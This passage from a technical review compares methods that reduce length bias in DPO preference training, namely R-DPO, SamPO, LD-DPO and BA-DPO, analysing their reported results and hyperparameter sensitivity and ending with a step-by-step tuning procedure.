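| R-DPO | −0.040 | −0.038 | 51.7% | 46.9% |

The accuracies come from another set of runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Those runs started from an earlier reference model, so their differences don't match the first column exactly.

When the two answers are similar in length, all four accuracies are within about two percentage points of 50%, the level expected by chance. Under DPO, this small model could predict little about the annotators' choices beyond their tendency to pick the longer answer.

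A rough calculation turns the last column into a preference. The longer answer wins 73% of the judgments in which one answer is much longer. Suppose a model scores the longer answer higher in a fraction $q$ of these pairs, regardless of which answer won. Its accuracy is then

$$0.73\,q + 0.27\,(1-q) = 0.27 + 0.46\,q$$

The formula gives a $q$ of 0.80 for DPO's 64.0%, 0.75 for SamPO, 0.56 for BA-DPO and 0.43 for R-DPO. It overestimates $q$ if a model has some real ability to tell which answer won. So the R-DPO model scored the shorter answer higher in at least 57% of pairs, although annotators preferred the longer one in nearly three out of four. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO reversed the bias instead of removing it.

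That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the narrow intervals for R-DPO's gap (±0.007 and ±0.004) would imply. Those intervals cover only the differences between training runs, and every run was scored on the same 3,035 held-out judgments. About 1,780 of these involve a much longer answer and 1,250 don't, which gives the gap a standard error of roughly 0.018 even if all the judgments are independent. They aren't quite independent, since four people judged each pair. R-DPO's gap of −0.04 is therefore about two standard errors below zero, and the matching result for the larger model is not separate confirmation, because it uses the same judgments. The difference between R-DPO and DPO is far too large to be chance.

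It is also unclear whether the gap should be zero. If longer answers are sometimes better, a good model should predict votes somewhat more accurately when lengths differ, which would make its gap positive. Pairs with very different lengths may also differ more in quality, which would make them easier to judge for reasons other than length. BA-DPO's near-zero gap shows that it treated the shared preference for length as bias, as designed, but the votes can't show whether that was correct.

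The gap does not always predict the token count. R-DPO's model scored short answers higher, but the answers it wrote were 22 tokens longer than the reference model's at the smaller size and 8 tokens longer at the larger. SamPO narrowed the gap but lengthened the answers. The gap depends on how a model scores texts that other models wrote, while answer length depends on what the model itself generates token by token, including when it stops.

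### Why SamPO's results conflict

SamPO produced shorter answers than DPO in every AlpacaEval 2 test in the removal table, but longer answers in both MultiPref tests. For the larger MultiPref model, the share of added length removed was −7 ± 9%, so the two methods may be equal. For the smaller model it was −38 ± 8%, a clear effect that also appeared in the runs from the earlier reference model, where answers averaged 418 tokens with SamPO and 385 with DPO. Ferrara and colleagues stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which probably hides some of the excess.

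The direction can change even for a single trained model. These are the differences between SamPO's and DPO's average lengths in the tests by Liu and colleagues, in tokens:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | −7 | −8 | – |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | −3 | +22 | −24 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | −35 | −16 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | −25 | −29 | −27 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | −17 | −1 | – |
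| Qwen2 7B, chat | −38 | +22 | +4 |

The Qwen2 chat model trained with SamPO wrote shorter answers than the DPO version to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, but longer ones to the MT-Bench questions (an average of 343 tokens, compared with 321). DPO had shortened the MT-Bench answers from the reference model's 359 tokens, so SamPO stayed closer to the reference length. MT-Bench is also small, so its averages are noisy.

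The original SamPO paper also has mixed results. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the two datasets that Park and colleagues had used. On HH, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and DPO's averaged 250. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were about 30% longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens against 54. The paper doesn't give the reference model's length for either dataset, so we can't calculate what share of DPO's added length SamPO removed.

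SamPO's greatest success appears to be on HH, but DPO's answers there may have been long because the model failed to stop, not because they had more content. Answers were limited to 256 tokens and DPO's averaged 250, so nearly all of them ran close to the limit (at most 11% can have been under 200 tokens). Lu and colleagues also always chose the most probable next token, which can trap a small model in repetition. The same table gives R-DPO an average of 246.28 tokens on HH, identical to the figure for an unrelated method, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

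None of these papers tests why SamPO's results differ. I think the most promising explanation is how often each dataset's labels favor the longer answer. Lu and colleagues found that the shorter answer wins in at least 27,000 of UltraFeedback's about 61,000 pairs, so the longer one wins in at most 56% of pairs. In MultiPref, the longer answer wins 73% of the judgments in which the lengths differ by half or more.

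This matters because, in the toy model of stopping, pairs where the longer answer wins push a SamPO model in the opposite direction from pairs where the shorter one wins. After they offset each other, 12% of the push remains with a 56 to 44 split and 46% with a 73 to 27 split. DPO's push toward length fades as the model's answers grow, while SamPO's doesn't, so SamPO could add more length than DPO on data like MultiPref but not on UltraFeedback. A direct test would train SamPO on a part of MultiPref in which long and short answers win equally often. If this explanation is right, the extra length should disappear.

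Distance from the reference model may add to this. On MultiPref, KL divergence per token was 0.044 with SamPO and 0.033 with DPO for the smaller model, and 0.022 and 0.018 for the larger one. SamPO counts fewer tokens of the longer answer, which tends to keep margins small and gradient weights high, so the model keeps moving. Moving further should strengthen the data's effect on length, whether that effect is to lengthen or shorten answers. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SamPO for one pass, its answers were 424 tokens long with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and 317 with a $\beta$ of 0.01, which lets the model move much further. On MultiPref, the extra movement may have made answers longer instead. Comparing DPO and SamPO at equal KL divergence would show how much of the difference between them comes from this extra movement.

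Other explanations fit less well:

- **The sign of the log-ratios.** If they are positive, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the shorter answer won, and SamPO takes that advantage away. But Ferrara and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the chosen answers, and log-ratios usually fall below zero after that.
- **The length of training.** The MultiPref runs made little more than one pass through the data. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, SamPO's answers were still at 420 tokens after one pass and reached 375 only after three. But Liu and colleagues also made one pass, and SamPO shortened their models' answers on AlpacaEval 2.
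- **Model size.** The clearest lengthening occurred in models with 0.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. The 2.8-billion-parameter model is also the one with the large reduction on HH, though.
- **Differences in code.** The MultiPref runs used a separate implementation of SamPO, which may sample tokens differently. That could add noise, but there is no obvious reason for noise to make answers longer.

Even where SamPO works, it reduces the added length only mildly. In the Tulu 2 experiment, DPO plus a supervised loss on the chosen answers removed 58% of the added length, nearly twice SamPO's share. TDPO, a variant that limits how far each token's distribution can move from the reference model, removed 75%. Neither method was designed to control length, but both had lower length-controlled win rates than SamPO (13.5% and 11.5%, against 17.6%).

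### Win rates as context

Length-controlled win rates give some idea of whether the shorter answers got worse, but they are even harder to compare across papers than lengths are. Before further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 38.3% in the tests by Liu and colleagues and 22.9% in those by Lu and colleagues. That gap is larger than most differences between methods.

Within the tests by Liu and colleagues, LD-DPO had the highest rate in all six settings, and SamPO beat DPO in all six. R-DPO beat DPO in four. Lu and colleagues found R-DPO slightly behind DPO on Tulu 2, at 13.4% against 15.0%. A more recent comparison by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, gives the best result for each method after tuning:

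| Model and training data | DPO | R-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat, first dataset | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat, second dataset | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 25.4% | 25.2% |

Three of the four differences are negligible. A length penalty doesn't seem to cost much by this measure, or to gain much either.

Cutting length too far may lower quality. In MT-Bench tests by Liu and colleagues, R-DPO's answers were about 20 tokens shorter than the reference model's for all three base models, and they scored lower than DPO's each time (6.16 against 6.73 for Qwen2, on a ten-point scale). LD-DPO stayed closer to the reference length and scored slightly higher than DPO. The judge's bias toward long answers could explain part of R-DPO's lower scores, but LD-DPO's answers were also shorter than DPO's and didn't lose points.

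On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues scored the answers with a small reward model. For the 8-billion-parameter policy model, the scores follow length almost exactly. Average score and average length both increase from the reference model (which scored 4.9) to R-DPO (5.7), BA-DPO (6.1), DPO (6.5) and SamPO (6.7). These scores therefore can't be used to tell whether shorter answers scored lower because they were worse or only because they were shorter. For the smaller policy model, the scores don't follow length. R-DPO's answers were 74 tokens shorter than DPO's but scored about the same (−0.74 against −0.66), a difference well within the variation between runs.

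## What has to be tuned and what happens when it is set wrong

R-DPO needs a penalty coefficient, which ranges from 0.005 to 0.05 in the table below. LD-DPO needs a tail weight between 0 and 1. SamPO adds no constant to DPO. BA-DPO learns the size of its correction, but the developer has to define what counts as long and choose a second learning rate. All four also use DPO's $\beta$, which affects length by itself.

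### R-DPO's penalty coefficient

| Training data | Penalty coefficient α | β | Starting weight if the longer answer won by 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Park and colleagues) | 0.005, 0.01 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| TL;DR (Park and colleagues) | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.17, 0.02 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-2 (Park and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| UltraFeedback (Lu and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
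| UltraFeedback (Liu and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| MultiPref (Ferrara and colleagues) | 0.005, 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.40, 0.17 |

With a length penalty coefficient of 0.005, a pair whose preferred answer is 80 tokens longer keeps most of the weight it would have in plain DPO, where its starting weight is 0.50. With a coefficient of 0.05, the pair has almost no weight.

Much of the spread comes from the length of the answers. R-DPO adds $\alpha$ times the length gap to the margin, so a dataset with smaller gaps needs a larger $\alpha$ for the same effect. Answer lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens on HH and 14 on TL;DR. If the two answers in a pair varied independently, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 104 tokens on HH and 19 on TL;DR, though real gaps are probably smaller because both answers respond to the same prompt. By these estimates, a gap of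 one standard deviation adds about 1.0 to the margin with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 on HH or 0.05 on TL;DR.

This also supports the smaller of the two sets of TL;DR values in Park and colleagues' paper. The larger values, 0.2 and 0.5, would add about 4 and 10 for a typical gap, far more than in any of the main HH tests. The HH values aren't entirely consistent either, because the captions of the sample answers give 0.05.

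The other part of the spread comes from $\beta$, since the discount per token at the optimum is $\alpha/\beta$. Lu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$ everywhere, but set $\beta$ to 0.05 on HH and 0.5 on TL;DR. The discount was therefore 0.2 nats per token on HH and only 0.02 on TL;DR.

The coefficient $\alpha$ doesn't predict the result, even with the same data and the same $\beta$. On UltraFeedback, $\alpha = 0.01$ brought Tulu 2 back to about its reference length. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ did the same for most of Liu and colleagues' models, but removed only 29% of the added length from Phi-2. The amount of training may explain some of this difference, since Phi-2 had about 500 updates and Liu and colleagues' models had about 1,900 at the same learning rate.

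### SamPO still depends on β

Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SamPO for one pass through UltraFeedback at five values of $\beta$:

| β | Mean length in tokens | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 421 | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| 0.5 | 424 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.3 | 422 | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| 0.1 | 420 | 29.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.05 | 396 | 30.0% | 27.6% |
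| 0.01 | 317 | 33.1% | 24.8% |

$\beta$ hardly affects answer length at 0.1 or above. Below 0.1, answers shrink quickly as $\beta$ falls, and at 0.01 they are 104 tokens shorter than before training. The win rates with and without length adjustment then diverge, so the choice between 0.01 and 0.1 depends on how much one trusts the adjustment.

In the DPO objective, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, although Lu and colleagues write that it encourages the model to explore a larger space. The sweep fits the first description, since the length-controlled win rate is closest to the untrained model's at $\beta = 0.5$.

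A smaller $\beta$ doesn't always shorten answers. It lengthened them in Park and colleagues' tests of plain DPO. Lu and colleagues didn't run a matching sweep of plain DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it is unclear how much of the shortening comes from SamPO. They also found that SamPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's on HH but longer on TL;DR. This contrast is hard to interpret because the two tests used values of $\beta$ that differ by a factor of ten.

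### LD-DPO's tail weight

Liu and colleagues tried tail weights from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, all at $\beta = 0.1$. The best value was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For the corresponding base models it was 0.1 to 0.2 lower.

They interpret this as a property of the model. They define the length sensitivity coefficient as one minus the best tail weight, and argue that more capable models have lower coefficients because such models learn more from the extra text in a long answer. Three model families are limited evidence for this claim, particularly since the best weights for Llama 3 and Qwen2 differ by a single step of the sweep.

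Setting the tail weight too low seems fairly harmless. Below 0.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's benchmark scores fell somewhat and its answers hardly got any shorter. The tail weight also can't go below zero, whereas R-DPO's coefficient has no upper limit.

The sweep may also inflate LD-DPO's advantage over R-DPO, which Liu and colleagues ran only at $\alpha = 0.05$. They judged the tail weights by benchmark results and mention no separate validation set. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If ten settings were equally good and had independent errors, the best would look about 1.5 standard errors too good, or about 2.6 percentage points for a chat model on AlpacaEval 2. LD-DPO led R-DPO by 1.9 to 2.9 points on the three chat models. The real inflation is smaller because every run answered the same prompts, but I wouldn't treat a lead of that size as established until someone has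 tuned both methods equally.

### BA-DPO's settings

BA-DPO has no strength to set, but Ferrara and colleagues had to make several other choices, and some of them can undo the correction.

The threshold determines which pairs the method corrects. At a length ratio of 1.25, 73% of MultiPref judgments involve a long answer, and at a ratio of 3 only 21% do, but the offline estimate of the bias barely changes (0.91 against 1.05). All the training runs used a ratio of 1.5, so the effect of the threshold on the trained model's answers is unknown.

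The bias needs its own learning rate because it has to change much faster than the model's weights. Ferrara and colleagues train it with a separate Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.01. Adam moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate per step, so the bias takes about 80 of the 1,000 steps to reach 0.8. At the 0.5-billion-parameter model's rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the bias would reach only about 0.0005 by the end of the run, and the method would amount to plain DPO.

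The model's learning rate matters for the same reason. Ferrara and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of all the weights, on the data with invented names:

| Learning rate for the model | Shift toward women's names removed | Shift toward Black-coded names removed | Learned bias toward women's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 93% | 84% | 0.68 |
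| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 72% | 55% | 0.67 |

At the higher rate, the model learns part of the preference before the bias has grown. The learned bias ends at almost the same value at both rates, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. These are single runs, and there is no such test for length.

Giving each of the 227 MultiPref annotators a free bias with no shared mean removed only 17% of the added length, compared with 51% for a single pooled bias in the same set of runs.

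Leaving out a correlated attribute can also weaken the correction. When Ferrara and colleagues declared women's names but not Black-coded names, BA-DPO removed 28% of the shift toward women's names, down from about 90%, and almost none of the shift related to Black-coded names. A developer who declares length should therefore consider what else annotators like about long answers, such as headings and lists.

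### An R-DPO run that collapsed

Ferrara and colleagues also trained their 0.5-billion-parameter model on MultiPref with R-DPO at $\alpha = 0.02$. They call this the published strength, but in Park and colleagues' paper it appears only for TL;DR, where the answers are short summaries. The table compares it with other runs that started from the same reference model:

| Method | Mean length in tokens | Reward model score | Accuracy, similar lengths | Accuracy, one answer much longer |
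|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 294.6 | −1.15 | – | – |
| DPO | 385.4 | −0.67 | 52.1% | 64.0% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 309.7 | −0.90 | 51.7% | 46.9% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.02 | 137.8 | −1.49 | 46.7% | 28.7% |

Quadrupling the coefficient shortened the answers by more than half. The reward model scored them lower than answers from the reference model, which had no preference training.

Ferrara and colleagues write that the collapsed model prefers the shorter answer two times in three, but its 28.7% accuracy implies a stronger preference. A model that always scored the shorter answer higher would be right about 27% of the time, so the collapsed model must have scored the shorter answer higher in nearly every pair.

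The gradient weights suggest how this happened. In MultiPref pairs with a length gap of 200 tokens, the longer answer wins 73% of the time. Plain DPO starts every pair with the same weight, so pairs won by the shorter answer have 27% of the total weight. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the length term is 1.0 and their share rises to 50%. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the term is 4.0 and their share is 95%, so the model learns almost entirely from this minority of pairs.

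A larger $\alpha$ also keeps the weight high for longer on pairs whose shorter answer won. If that answer is 200 tokens shorter and $\alpha = 0.02$, the weight stays above one half until the margin reaches 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, that requires the log-ratio of the short answer to be 40 nats above that of the long one. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the weight falls to one half at a difference of 10 nats.

This account doesn't explain why $\alpha = 0.05$ was safe on UltraFeedback, where the same calculation gives the shorter winners almost all of the weight. The UltraFeedback models had at least 2.7 billion parameters, so the collapsed model's small size may have contributed to its collapse. Ferrara and colleagues report results at $\alpha = 0.02$ only for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with a single seed, and they report none for values between 0.005 and 0.02.

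### From length to formatting

The collapsed model also used more Markdown, at a rate of 0.70 compared with 0.62 for DPO. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure DPO had put on length moved to formatting.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one run on 300 prompts, where a difference of 0.08 is about two standard errors. Ferrara and colleagues also adjust the rate so that short answers don't automatically lower it, by reweighting each model's answers to match the lengths of the reference model's. When the answers average 138 tokens and the target is 295, the few long answers heavily influence the adjusted rate. At $\alpha = 0.005$ the rate was 0.63, no different from DPO's.

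Nor does the R-DPO loss call for such a shift. Among answers of $n$ tokens to the same prompt, the penalty is a constant factor that cancels at the exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x, |y|=n) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-\alpha n/\beta}}{\sum_{|y'|=n}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,e^{-\alpha n/\beta}}$$

The result doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so at a given length, the ideal R-DPO model would use Markdown exactly as often as the ideal DPO model. If the increase is real, it comes from imperfect training or from a change in which prompts get the longer answers.

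Ferrara and colleagues connect their result to *Reward Bias Substitution*, in which Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can push a model toward another. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the penalty subtracted $\lambda/100$ per token, so an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by $\lambda$ points. They ran four seeds for each $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8.

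Only the models trained with the penalty became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended questions, so the penalty rather than reinforcement learning itself caused the change. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change.

The GRPO result is relevant to R-DPO because both methods subtract a per-token penalty from a reward, and their optima have the same form. A caveat adds tokens, so a model can drop its caveats to shorten its answers even if nothing rewards confidence. But GRPO applies the penalty to new answers throughout training, while R-DPO only changes the weights of fixed pairs, so the experiment shows a risk to check for in R-DPO but not how large it is likely to be.

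The DPO studies offer only indirect evidence on that risk. Lu and colleagues found that R-DPO and DPO scored about the same on TruthfulQA, but they used its multiple-choice version, a format that did not reveal the damage in the GRPO experiment. On GSM8K, which requires worked answers, Liu and colleagues found that R-DPO scored about 3 points below DPO for the Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models, slightly above it for the Qwen2 base model, and within 1.2 points of it for the three chat models.

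Lamparth and colleagues' theory covers DPO directly. They prove that scores on a fixed set of existing answers cannot be used to distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. That requires measuring several features at once in the trained model's own answers. The held-out gap is a score on existing answers, so a gap near zero doesn't establish that a correction worked. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the evidence they consider necessary.

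### Library support and released models

Of the four methods, LD-DPO is the easiest to try, because the TRL library already includes it. Lu and colleagues have released code for SamPO, and Ferrara and colleagues have released code for BA-DPO along with the configuration of every experiment. R-DPO requires one extra line of code in any DPO implementation.

Released models trained with these methods or close relatives include Storm-7B (R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.02$) and Limite 1B (length-normalized DPO, $\beta = 5$). That $\beta$ suits only a loss that averages over tokens, so it doesn't carry over to SamPO or R-DPO, which sum over tokens.

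### A tuning procedure

1. **Run plain DPO first.** Fix $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes, then measure the length of the reference model's and the DPO model's answers on prompts like those the model will face. If DPO adds little length, there is nothing to correct. If $\beta$ changes later, measure again.

2. **Measure the preference for length in the labels.** Fit the logistic regression $P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha(|y_1| - |y_2|)\big)$ to the training pairs. The fitted $\alpha$ is the R-DPO coefficient that would treat the whole preference as bias. For MultiPref, a rough version divides the log-odds of 0.99 by the typical gap, giving about 0.005 for gaps of 200 tokens and 0.01 for gaps of 100. The longer answer wins at most 56% of UltraFeedback pairs, so the same calculation gives 0.003 or less for gaps of 80 tokens.

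3. **Start from a moderate setting.** For R-DPO, start at the fitted coefficient and at most double it between runs, stopping before the answers become shorter than the reference model's. The UltraFeedback studies used much larger values than the labels suggest, so some doubling may be necessary. For LD-DPO, start at 0.5, after checking on the first batch whether the code also applies the tail weight to the reference model. For SamPO, compare $\beta = 0.1$ with 0.05. For BA-DPO, start the pooled bias at the offline estimate. In the one test of this on MultiPref, it removed 62% of the added length, compared with 51% when the bias started at zero.

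4. **Give every method the same number of trials.** Choose settings on validation prompts and keep the final benchmark for the end. Ferrara and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter LoRA runs took 7 to 9 hours each on one A100 graphics processor, so trying four values costs about 28 to 36 hours.

5. **Examine the model's own answers.** Besides length, track the Markdown rate among answers of similar length, how confident the answers sound and how accurate they are on open-ended questions. Also check accuracy on held-out pairs of similar length. In the collapsed run it fell from 52% to 47%, a warning that doesn't depend on a judge's taste for long answers.

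6. **Repeat the chosen setting with at least three seeds.** As the one unusually long run of pooled BA-DPO on Mistral showed, a single run can make a setting look much better or worse than it is.
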